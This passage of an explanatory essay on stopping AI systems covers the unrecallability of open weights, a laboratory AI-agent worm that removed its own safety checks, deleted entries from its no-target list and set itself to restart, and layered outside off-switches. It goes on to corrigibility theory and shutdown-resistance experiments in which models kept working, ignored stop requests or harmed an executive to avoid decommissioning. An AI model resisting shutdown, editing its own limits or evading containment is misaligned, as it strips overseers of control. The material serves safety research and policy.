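A developer that publishes an AI model's weights is in a similar position once people have downloaded them. Deleting the official download, like restoring the settings on M.E.Doc's update server, prevents new deliveries from that source but doesn't affect existing copies. Other people supply the software that runs the weights, and it works without an internet connection or the developer's permission. If a developer supplied its own software with a permission check, users could remove the check or run the weights with other software.

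Microsoft was unable to recall a family of language models called WizardLM-2 after a team of its researchers published them in April 2024. The team took the models down soon afterwards, saying they had forgotten to test them for toxic output, which was required before release. People who had already downloaded the weights put copies back online, and others went on using them. Nobody had shown that the models were dangerous, so hosting sites had little reason to remove the copies. The sites might act faster against a model that helped people make weapons, but they couldn't delete it from anyone's own computer.

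The AI company Runway took down its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, in August 2024. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working until their users pointed them to another copy. This inconvenience may be enough to discourage a casual user but not someone who particularly wants the model.

Several parties can still make a withdrawn model harder to get or less attractive to use:

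| Action | Effect on new users | Effect on people who have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer deletes the official download | They must find another copy | None |
| Hosting sites remove other copies | Copies become harder to find | None |
| Cloud companies refuse to run the model | They need their own chips | The same, if they were renting |
| Developer publishes a safer version | They may choose it instead | It helps only if they switch |

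Cloud companies have the most influence over the largest models, which need several expensive chips to run at a useful speed, but a small model can run on a laptop. Hosting sites can automatically block exact copies of a banned file, but even a slight change to the weights produces a different file, so they also have to look for altered versions. Everyone who runs an open-weight model decides for themselves whether to replace it, so a safer release will mostly attract people who had no harmful plans.

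Developers can do little once a model's weights are public, so the most effective precautions come before release. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it acknowledged that it could not revoke access if attackers retrained them to cause harm. It had therefore tried such retraining on the larger model to see how capable it could become at biology and hacking. Even the retrained version fell short of the level OpenAI classes as high risk. But such a test can only use the methods known at the time, and the same weights may become more dangerous if someone later finds a better way to retrain the model or gives it better tools.

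### Benefits that also depend on permanence

Official assessments don't treat the lack of recall as enough reason to keep all weights private. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report credits open-weight models with large benefits for research and business, especially for people with fewer resources. It also warns, as the first edition did, that nobody can recall them, and notes that people can run them without monitoring. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish weights, partly because start-ups can then build on a model without depending on its maker, and organisations with sensitive data can keep that data on their own machines.

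Some of these benefits exist only because the developer can't take the model back. When Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, every customer lost access for more than two weeks. A company running an open-weight model on its own servers would have kept access, whatever happened to the developer. A researcher can also repeat an experiment years later on the same open-weight model, while a hosted one may have changed or disappeared.

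Unlike a worm, an ordinary model doesn't spread by itself, so for most models, being unable to recall copies does little harm. The harm grows with what the worst person with a copy can do with it, and the risk lasts as long as copies exist. NotPetya's outbreak was largely over in a day because each copy could spread only until its computer restarted, whereas a model can keep working for years.

A developer that is unsure about a model can offer it only as a hosted service at first and publish the weights later, but once it has published them, it can't go back to hosted-only access. The main argument against waiting is that holding back a model prevents little harm if someone else has already published an equally capable one. That argument is strong for a model that resembles several others, but it doesn't apply to the first model with a dangerous new ability, because no public copies exist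 until its developer publishes it.

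## Switches inside the program and switches outside it

An off-switch can be part of the program it stops, like WannaCry's web check or Stuxnet's expiry date. It can also be part of something the program needs to run, such as its chips, power supply or network connection. A switch inside the program works only while that part of the code stays unchanged. Changing two bytes made copies of WannaCry ignore the stop signal, but a person had to make the change because WannaCry couldn't rewrite itself.

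An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary program that passes information to the model and carries out the commands the model writes. If the agent has permission to edit the harness's files, it can also edit any off-switch stored in them.

### A worm that runs on an AI model

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, saw this happen in a laboratory. The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, built a worm controlled by an AI agent and released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical servers. The network imitated a company's, with Linux and Windows computers and small connected devices. The agent used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven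 days each, and didn't help the worm after launching it.

WannaCry always broke in through the same flaw, so Microsoft's patch protected computers from it. The AI worm worked out an approach for each machine it found. In an average run, it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and put working copies of itself on 20.4. It took about five days to reach half the network because the agent had to query the model hundreds of times for each target. By comparison, the number of computers infected with Code Red initially doubled every 23 minutes.

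The test network was much easier to attack than a real one. The researchers gave every machine at least one security hole, none ran defensive software, and each could connect to all the others. Even so, only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and the worm made up for failures by trying again. The experiment therefore shows that such a worm can work, but not how far it would spread on a network where most machines are patched and someone is monitoring activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar assessment and adds that defenders could still interrupt the worm's spread by dividing up the network, cancelling passwords, isolating machines and installing patches.

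Where the model runs matters most for stopping the worm. Guan and colleagues designed the worm to install its own copy of the model whenever it captured a machine with a suitable GPU. Copies of the worm on weaker machines would send their requests to that machine, or to another GPU machine if it became unavailable. No AI company could stop the worm by closing an account, and police would have no command server to seize.

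The main runs didn't test whether the worm could supply its own model. The researchers had too few GPUs, so they ran the model on a shared pool outside the test network. They could have left every copy of the worm without a model by switching off the pool, but a real victim would not have that option. In a separate test, the agent was given administrator access to GPU machines and managed to set up the model on them in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The worm could therefore probably have supplied itself, though less reliably than the pool did.

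### Limits that the agent removed

The researchers had stored some limits in the worm's own code, including a list of machines it was supposed to leave alone. Copies sometimes took a machine off the list before targeting it. Copies also removed a safety check that had wrongly prevented new copies from starting on some operating systems. Nobody had told the agent to do either. It seems to have treated the safety check like any other fault that stopped a program from running.

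The worm still never left the laboratory. The main containment was in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines on the physical server. The hypervisor applied rules about which network traffic could leave a virtual machine, and an agent with full control of that machine had no access to those rules. When the worm tried to download software from the internet, it received stored copies from a server inside the laboratory. Another program checked an essential network setting every 60 seconds and restored it if necessary.

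Guan and colleagues draw from this the general rule that "agent-controlled code must never be trusted to enforce its own sandbox." Whatever enforces a limit has to be somewhere the agent can't access. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, reaches much the same conclusion from theoretical work on whether designers can make an agent accept being turned off. Perez argues that where this work can't guarantee a stop from inside the agent, regulators should require external layers that don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

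An outside layer can also have faults. When the researchers reviewed their containment after the experiments, they found a small gap in the hypervisor's rules that could have let a copy send one-way messages to a few services on the hypervisor, though not to the internet. They closed the gap in the design they recommend for future work. An agent that found a serious flaw in the hypervisor might have been able to change the rules. For this reason, cloud companies that run strangers' programs often use simpler hypervisors with fewer features to attack.

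Switches inside the program are still useful. A program that receives a command to stop can save its work or finish a bank transfer first, whereas cutting the power stops it immediately, even partway through a task. Relying only on an internal switch is dangerous because the program may ignore the command.

### A permit to start

Before each copy of the laboratory worm started, it also had to get a launch permit from a server on the hypervisor. The server granted a permit only if the request came from the test network and all the containment rules were in place. It proved its identity with a cryptographic signature, so an unrelated server at the same address couldn't grant a permit by accident.

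WannaCry's check worked the other way round:

| Program | If the expected server answers | If no server answers |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | It quits | It attacks |
| Laboratory worm | It starts, if the server grants a permit | It quits |

The laboratory AI worm needed a permit to start and quit by default without one. If a researcher had copied it to a laptop and started it by mistake, it would have found no permit server and quit. It didn't have to renew the permit later, so refusing new permits could prevent new copies from starting but couldn't halt the ones already running.

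Guan and colleagues call the permit a guard against accidents rather than a security boundary, because anyone with the source code could delete the check. Copies of the worm did remove part of the permit system, a safety check that ran inside the worm and was supposed to confirm that it was on a virtual machine. Copies couldn't edit the server's check on where a request came from, because that check was outside the worm.

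Stopping by default therefore doesn't protect a switch that the program can edit. Chip licences also make stopping the default, but they do so in hardware, where changing the agent's code makes no difference. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests to Hall an especially short licence, under which a data-centre chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute.

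### The copy that staff missed

In one run, the researchers accidentally packaged the worm with a file containing administrator passwords for the test network. The agent found the passwords and shared them with its other copies, which then spread much faster than usual. After 80 hours, the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one. That copy still had the passwords, and the worm spread through the network again.

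Guan and colleagues left this run out of their averages, and no other run involved leaked passwords of this kind. But conditions for a complete shutdown were very favorable, because the researchers had built the worm, had a list of all 33 machines, and could log in to each one. A company dealing with a real worm may not know how many computers it owns.

Missing one copy matters more for a program that copies itself than for one that doesn't. If the number of copies doubles every *d* days, and somebody stops all but one of *N* copies, the worm returns to its previous size after

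delay = *d* × log₂ *N*

Stopping 31 of 32 copies sets the worm back by five doublings, which is 25 days if it doubles every five days but only five days if it doubles daily. Stopping 1,023 of 1,024 copies sets it back by only ten doublings. The laboratory worm didn't follow this doubling pattern exactly, since its numbers grew at a fairly steady rate at first and then levelled off. A worm on a much larger network could follow the pattern more closely.

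The delay is still useful if defenders use it to find the last copy or remove whatever helped the worm spread. In the excluded run, changing the leaked passwords would probably have made the second wave much slower, even with one copy still running.

Defenders need evidence from outside the program to confirm that every copy is off. Guan and colleagues couldn't rely on the worm's activity logs alone when they measured its success, because copies could edit the code that wrote those logs. So after each experiment they logged in to every machine separately and looked for running copies and other traces. They also tested from the hypervisor whether the worm's remote access to each machine worked. They reported an infection only where the logs and the outside checks agreed.

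The same checks would work for a shutdown, but defenders would have to repeat them. In two runs, a copy had set the machine to restart it if somebody stopped it. An inspector who looked just after stopping the copy would have found nothing, and the copy would have come back later. The researchers removed these restart settings when they found them. They hadn't asked for this behaviour either, and the agent didn't need it to succeed.

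Silence on the network is weaker evidence that a worm is gone than direct inspection, since a silent copy may be on a closed laptop. Surviving copies can reinfect cleaned machines, so a careful shutdown would isolate the machines, stop the copies, and reconnect each machine only after repairing whatever let the worm in.

### From the chip to the customer's account

Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sort outside switches by level, from chips and buildings up to networks and software. At each level, an owner can use the switch narrowly or broadly, and broad use generally disrupts more people. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, identify who would have to act at most of these levels in the United States. Taken together, the two analyses give roughly this picture:

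| Level | Who controls the switch | Narrow use | Broad use | Who else is affected by broad use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centre | Data centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Shut down the building | Every customer in the building |
| Electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Cut off one data centre | Cut off a wider area | Everyone on the same supply |
| Network | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre operators | Block one address | Cut connections between many addresses | Other services that use those connections |
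| Software | Developer, the company using the model, or cloud company | Suspend one account | Shut down the model | Every customer of the model |

**Chips and data centres.** Disconnecting one chip disrupts very little, but the operator has to know which chip to disconnect, and a large model usually runs on several at once. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also lists limits on interconnect, the links through which chips exchange data. These limits could keep chips from running a large model together while leaving each one available for smaller jobs. They would not stop the Toronto worm, because its model needs only one chip.

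Nobody has to find the right chip to shut down the whole data center, but the operator has to cooperate. Colgan and colleagues warn that the operator may be unwilling or impossible to reach, or that somebody may have broken into its systems. The shutdown also cuts off customers unconnected to the incident, which might include a hospital or a bank.

Colgan and colleagues put cutting the power last on their list of responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. It may also fail, because data centres have backup power. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after their grid connection was cut off. Someone would then have to go to the site and turn off the backup supply too.

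The authorities would also have to find the building where the system is running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so it can run in many more places, including small ones that attract little attention. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that the authorities have identified. If the system could restart elsewhere faster than the authorities could find it and issue an order, cutting the power would probably not work.

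A sudden stop can also be dangerous. Perez notes that in a chemical plant it can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so operators shut the equipment down in a set order. An AI system that controls equipment might need a similar procedure. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a shutdown plan should establish how connected systems will react and which services must continue by independent means.

**Networks.** A network block is less disruptive than a power cut, but it leaves the program running. An agent that needs a model on a distant server can do little without a connection. A copy of the Toronto worm with its own model could keep attacking other computers inside the same company, so defenders would also have to block traffic between those computers. To isolate a whole data centre, the authorities might need many private companies to act, and the system could escape through one missed connection.

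The target of an attack can also use a network switch. When about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. Hugging Face could protect its own systems immediately, but it couldn't turn off agents running on another company's servers or tell that company to do so.

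The software level allows the most precise action. Anthropic, for example, can slow, suspend or end one organisation's access to its models, and can block or change individual outputs. *Beyond Training* notes that the company hasn't fully published its criteria for these actions, so customers can't always predict them. OpenAI's Control Room stops one research job without affecting the others.

A developer can also cancel an agent's passwords and access keys. This fails if the agent has accounts that nobody knows about, and Colgan and colleagues report that agents have obtained and used such accounts in tests. As with copies of a model running elsewhere, the switch works only on the parts of the system that the developer knows about and controls.

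### Choosing between the levels

Feldgoise and colleagues recommend finding the least disruptive switch or combination of switches that will halt the incident. For a criminal using a commercial model through an ordinary account, that might mean blocking an internet address, restricting the account or disconnecting some chips. Stopping an agent that had escaped without its operator noticing might require broader action at several levels, coordinated among more companies.

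How much the people in charge have to shut down depends largely on how much they know. They can suspend a single account if they know it is responsible, but they may have to shut down a whole building if they know only that the agent is running somewhere inside. Better monitoring therefore makes a shutdown faster and less disruptive.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" because somebody can unplug a cable. He thinks a global cut-off would be almost impossible, but that local action could have been enough for the incidents so far.

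In practice, the necessary switch is often missing. Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of those, nobody had stopped the system. Among cases where a stop would have been possible in principle, the main obstacle for AI agents and for systems that caused physical harm was the lack of a technical means to stop them. Because the models classified incidents from written reports, the exact percentage is less reliable than the general pattern.

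### When an outside switch isn't really outside

Whether a switch is outside an agent depends on what the agent can access, not on where the switch is. A data centre's management software is separate from the agent's code and may run in another city. But an agent with an administrator's password for it can change that software's settings as easily as it can edit its own harness.

Colgan and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. An agent might break into the computer systems that would carry out a shutdown order. It might also send its operators false records, so nobody realises an order is necessary, or persuade the person in charge not to give one. In their fictional example, an agent breaks into a few hundred organisations over several weeks while its operator's monitoring shows nothing unusual.

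Adding a second switch improves safety less if both switches can fail for the same reason. Suppose that each of two switches has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both will fail only 1% of the time. If both switches depend on the same password, an agent that steals it can disable both, and the second switch adds almost no protection against that agent. The Toronto laboratory's four layers of containment were not fully independent either, because more than one depended on the hypervisor.

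Separate passwords, staff and monitoring would make it harder for one break-in to disable everything. A hand-operated switch gives even more protection, since an agent can't use a stolen password to plug a cable back in. But the person at the data centre still has to know which cable to pull, and may be relying on a screen that the agent can change.

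## Whether an AI system would resist its off-switch

Shutdown resistance is any behaviour by an AI system that prevents or delays its shutdown. An AI agent that can edit its own code, like the Toronto laboratory's worm, might disable an off-switch because stopping would keep it from finishing its task. WannaCry and Stuxnet had no goals, so they had no such reason to resist being stopped.

An AI system with a goal won't necessarily resist being shut down. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that acts as if it wants to win. MuZero has no information about its off-switch and no way to interfere with it, so people can turn it off whenever they like. The problem starts with systems that can take their own shutdown into account and act to influence it.

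### Why almost any goal favours staying on

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. It doesn't fear death, but it can't deliver the coffee if somebody switches it off on the way. Plans in which the robot stays on therefore achieve its goal more often than plans in which it doesn't. The same is true if the goal is to prove theorems or sell shoes. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, made this argument in 2008, and "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" is Stuart Russell's later summary of it.

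The argument shows only that most goals supply a reason to stay on. A system may have other goals that outweigh it, such as doing what people ask. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to build a system that would not have the reason in the first place. They call a system corrigible if it:

- tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
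- doesn't manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

Designers could reward an AI system for shutting down when somebody presses its switch, but the right size for the reward is hard to choose. Suppose an agent expects to earn 10 points by carrying on with its work. If shutting down earns it 3 points, it has an incentive to keep people away from the switch. If shutting down earns it 15, it has an incentive to get somebody to press the switch, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues prove both results for a simple model with two moves. Making the two rewards equal removes both incentives, but an agent that is indifferent to its switch also has no reason to repair it.

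*Corrigibility* (2015) also considered penalising deception and tampering. A penalty covers only what its designers thought to define, and the agent would still benefit from finding a way to deceive or tamper that the definition missed. None of the designs the paper examined met all its requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) judged that researchers had made little progress on goals that are both useful and corrigible.

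### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to benefit a person but doesn't know exactly what that person wants. The robot has an action in mind and three options. It can act at once, bypassing the off-switch. It can defer by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

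Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot doesn't know which, but a person who always judges correctly does:

acting at once = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

deferring = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth 4 more because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The robot keeps its off-switch working because the switch helps it achieve its own goal.

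Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, some good actions get blocked and some bad ones go ahead:

deferring = 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*

The value of deferring falls to 2 when *e* reaches 0.4. Beyond that point, the robot does better by ignoring the person. If the person decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth only 1.

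The limit depends on how confident the robot is. If it thinks the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is at least one half, deferring is the better choice as long as *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be.

| Robot's confidence in the action | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
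|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A robot that is 99% confident in its action gains almost nothing from its off-switch, and a person who errs one time in fifty is too unreliable for it to defer to. The calculation is the same whether or not the confidence is justified. A confident robot is the most likely to bypass its switch, and people most need the switch to work when that robot is mistaken.

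A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which gives the robot more reason to defer on important decisions. They also accept that a robot should sometimes ignore the switch, such as when a toddler presses it in a self-driving car on the way to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

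A robot with no idea what people want can't choose anything useful to propose, so designers can't solve the problem by making robots as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose between.

They also point out that, in the game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had already described a similar failure, in which programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and the system is unsure what produces it. The system might investigate whether drugs do, and it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging. It is uncertain about the facts but never questions the goal the programmers wrote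 down, which is where the mistake lies. Uncertainty makes a system accept shutdown only if the system treats the order to stop as evidence that it has misunderstood what people want.

### Thornley's theorem

Thornley leaves open what the agent's goal is and asks what follows from a few modest assumptions about its preferences. The agent can leave its off-switch alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. According to the theorem, an agent that prefers the outcome in which it stays on will reliably try to prevent the pressing. An agent that prefers the outcome in which it shuts down will reliably try to cause it. The theorem makes six assumptions:

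1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead.
3. It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the switch.
4. Shifting probability between outcomes it considers equally good makes no difference to it.
5. Its preferences are consistent, so that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
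6. It prefers a higher chance of whichever outcome it prefers.

This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about being on or off, but Thornley argues that useful agents will usually have such a preference. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts, and which always prefers more of them, might discover zero to five facts before an early shutdown or zero to five before a late one. That gives 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one, and a further proof shows that the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. This proof also assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes.

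Tampering with an off-switch usually takes time and effort, but that won't deter a patient agent. If the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it will give up today's 50 to make sure it is still running tomorrow. Developers want patient agents because an agent that can't work towards a later result isn't much use.

The third assumption is the easiest to attack, because developers could train an agent to dislike tampering with its switch. Thornley doubts that anyone could be sure the training had worked. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering it met in training, or its dislike might be too weak if it later had an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal. These doubts are reasonable, but they concern how sure developers can be and don't show that the training would fail. The theorem identifies the conditions that designers would have to break,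 but it doesn't predict that any particular model will resist.

Vincent Conitzer proposes working with the incentive by making shutdown the agent's main goal. As Perez describes the idea, a weak agent can't turn itself off, so it does its assigned work instead. An agent strong enough to defeat its containment would use that ability to shut itself down. The developers would then have to treat the shutdown as a warning and stop building stronger agents. Soares and colleagues found that an agent offered a large reward for shutdown might do harm to get people to turn it off, and Conitzer's design has to deal with that problem too.

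### Experiments on shutdown resistance

The best-known experiment is by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Thorstad (2026) describes the design in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Partway through a series of math problems, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

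The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs when they had an instruction to solve the problems but none to allow the shutdown. Adding an instruction to allow it reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the researchers explained that this applied even if the shutdown interrupted the task, and to 2% when they told it that shutdown had priority over literally everything else.

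Perez notes that models were also more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Developers usually put their most important rules in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that is supposed to outrank what a user types.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that still clearer instructions removed the resistance. Thorstad reports that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions also explained how to comply. They complied even when told that a more capable system would replace them. A general drive to survive is therefore an unlikely explanation for the original results, and the models seem to have been trying to finish the math problems.

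But the coffee robot doesn't have a survival drive either. A model that stays on because its problems are unfinished is following Omohundro's reasoning, just for one task. The results with clearer instructions show that in these models the tendency to follow instructions was stronger than the reason to stay on. Tests on math problems can't show whether that would still be true of systems trained to pursue much longer projects.

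Other tests have produced very different rates. In a study by Anthropic, leading models worked for a simulated company that was about to decommission them, and they took harmful action against the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. Perez contrasts this with a set of realistic, harmless scenarios in which models resisted shutdown at a rate of about 16%, one of the lowest rates among the kinds of misbehaviour tested. Perez adds that models in the more dramatic experiments often suspected they were being tested, and that nobody knows how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

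### Newer models and forged requests

*ShutdownMod*, published in October 2026 by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested seven newer models, though not the strongest available now. The researchers used recordings of agents doing programming work rather than an invented scenario. They cut each recording off and inserted a request to stop. With 150 recordings, six versions of the request, ten positions in each recording and seven models, they ran 63,000 tests.

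The requests carried a cryptographic signature that the agent could ask to have checked, so it could tell its operator from an impostor. Overall, agents failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' work. Non-compliance included refusing, carrying on or asking for a delay.

The researchers also ran a version with no signature. In a separate test, they planted false stop requests in files that the agent read during its work, where the right response was to ignore them. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands:

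| Model | Didn't comply, signature available | Didn't comply, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

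Without a signature, the models that best obeyed real requests to stop also tended to obey planted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom ignored its operator but stopped for most of the planted requests. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted requests, but also almost a quarter of the real ones. When the signature was available, Fable 5 obeyed every real request on these tasks, so much of the apparent resistance may have been caution about who was asking.

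Too much obedience has already caused trouble outside the laboratory. Perez describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights.

Doubts about the sender explain only some of the non-compliance. In the recordings of real developers' work, about 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had checked the signature and confirmed that it was genuine. Some agents said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When the request mentioned that the agent had used 95% of its budget, some took this as a reason to hurry up. Biyani and colleagues also counted agents as non-compliant if they agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. These agents accounted for almost a fifth of the cases in the developer recordings, so even the low overall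 rates include some confusion.

Perez points out that a model's refusal doesn't by itself keep anything running, because an operator can still stop the agent's harness or cancel its passwords. Refusals matter more as a warning about what an agent might do if it had access to the switch, which Biyani and colleagues didn't test. An agent would also get a perfect score on their test if it talked its operator out of ever sending a stop request.

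### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations and that future ones probably will too. He disputes the stronger claim, often used in arguments that AI could destroy humanity, that it is hard to build a competent agent that will stop when asked, even when continuing would cause a catastrophe.

Thorstad objects to the evidence mainly because nothing serious was at stake. A model that finishes its math problems after a shutdown warning hasn't hurt anyone, and it might behave differently if people urgently told it that it was about to hurt someone. Much of the case also depends on a single task used by Schlatter and colleagues, and after clear instructions the problem was largely confined to one of the 13 models.

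Thorstad makes a similar objection to Thornley's theorem. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting off the pavement to leaving it, yet drop it when its owner says so, because the order changes its preference. An AI agent could likewise prefer to stay on in general but prefer to shut down when asked, either because it cares about people's wishes or because the request is evidence of danger. The off-switch game is based on the second reason.

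The reply is that this assumes the agent is already fairly well behaved. An agent may be on course to cause a catastrophe because it doesn't care enough about people's wishes, and then telling it to stop won't help much. If it does care but has misunderstood the situation, an urgent request could work very well. Thorstad answers that failing to do exactly what people want is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of disaster, and that anyone who expects an agent to ignore such a warning has to argue for it. That seems right about the burden of proof, though a developer deciding whether to rely on an agent's cooperation might reasonably put the burden on those who expect it to cooperate.

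Other mathematical arguments depend on assumptions about which goals an agent will learn. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training leaves an agent's goals completely open in situations that didn't come up during training. Thorstad objects that models carry lessons over to new situations, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises related work by Turner and colleagues for reasoning from what most possible goals would favour, which is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave. It also argues that feasible technical solutions could deal with the threat.

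Thorstad's last objection is about lost reward. Thornley and others have developed a method for training agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Suppose an agent in a simple computer game can collect one coin before it shuts down, or two if it first presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets two coins. An agent trained this way chooses between the short and long games at random, and averages one and a half. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would get 100 and the trained agent would average 50.5.

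The method's developers acknowledge this loss, but they are trying to avoid an agent that will do whatever it takes to keep collecting coins, and the loss arises only in tasks where the agent can affect how long it runs. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown.

### What would count as stronger evidence

By Thorstad's standard, the case for worry would be stronger if several independent studies, using different tasks, found that models resisted shutdown when the request and the reason for it were clear and continuing would do serious harm. Researchers could simulate the harm, but the simulation would have to be convincing, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

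Biyani and colleagues have made tests somewhat more realistic. They asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 or higher. Those based on real developers' work averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same models gave to transcripts of genuine use. Biyani and colleagues suggest that future tests should let agents influence whether anyone sends the stop request, and should include models deliberately trained to have bad goals. Both changes would bring the tests closer to the situation that worries Thornley.

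A low refusal rate alone would not reassure people on Thornley's side. They would also want evidence that an agent's willingness to stop extends to situations unlike those in its training, and that it holds when the agent has a lot to gain by continuing. Getting that evidence probably requires a better understanding of what training does inside a model, because tests can sample only some of the situations an agent might meet. Perez also points out that a more capable system may be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would notice and avoiding only that. Fewer refusals could then mean that models had become either more willing to stop or better at recognising when somebody was checking.

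## Who may order a shutdown

Whether a stop order works is a separate question from who has the right to give it. In most of the malware cases, anyone who could use the switch was free to do so. Marcus Hutchins stopped WannaCry because he was the first to register a web address. Stuxnet's creators chose its stop date, and Flame's operators sent the removal command. Only the police and the FBI had to show that the law allowed their actions.

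### Changing software on a victim's computer

Hutchins didn't need permission because he never accessed anyone's computer. He put a server on the internet, and infected machines contacted it. A removal command changes what runs on somebody else's machine, which computer crime laws in the United States and Europe generally forbid without the owner's permission, even when the aim is to help. Sekoia, which had taken over PlugX's address, could have sent a removal command to every machine that contacted it, but left that decision to each country's authorities because the machines weren't its own.

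American computer crime law makes an exception for authorised police investigations, but the authorities still seek a judge's approval. For Coreflood in 2011, the government sued 13 unnamed operators and sought a restraining order under laws that let it stop ongoing fraud and illegal interception of communications. For PlugX, the FBI obtained search warrants. Since December 2016, federal rules have let a single judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more court districts. Legally, the FBI searches each infected machine and seizes the malware by deleting it.

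Europe has no common warrant of this kind, so each country relies on its own criminal procedure. The Paris prosecutor's office directed the French removal of PlugX. Germany's federal police described the Emotet clean-up as a criminal procedure measure that would secure evidence and let owners clean their systems. But a power to secure evidence doesn't obviously include a power to install new software on a victim's computer. The Emotet file also went to computers in countries whose courts had not approved it, whereas the Coreflood order covered only machines in the United States. The US Justice Department pointed out that foreign police, not FBI agents, had put the Emotet file on the servers.

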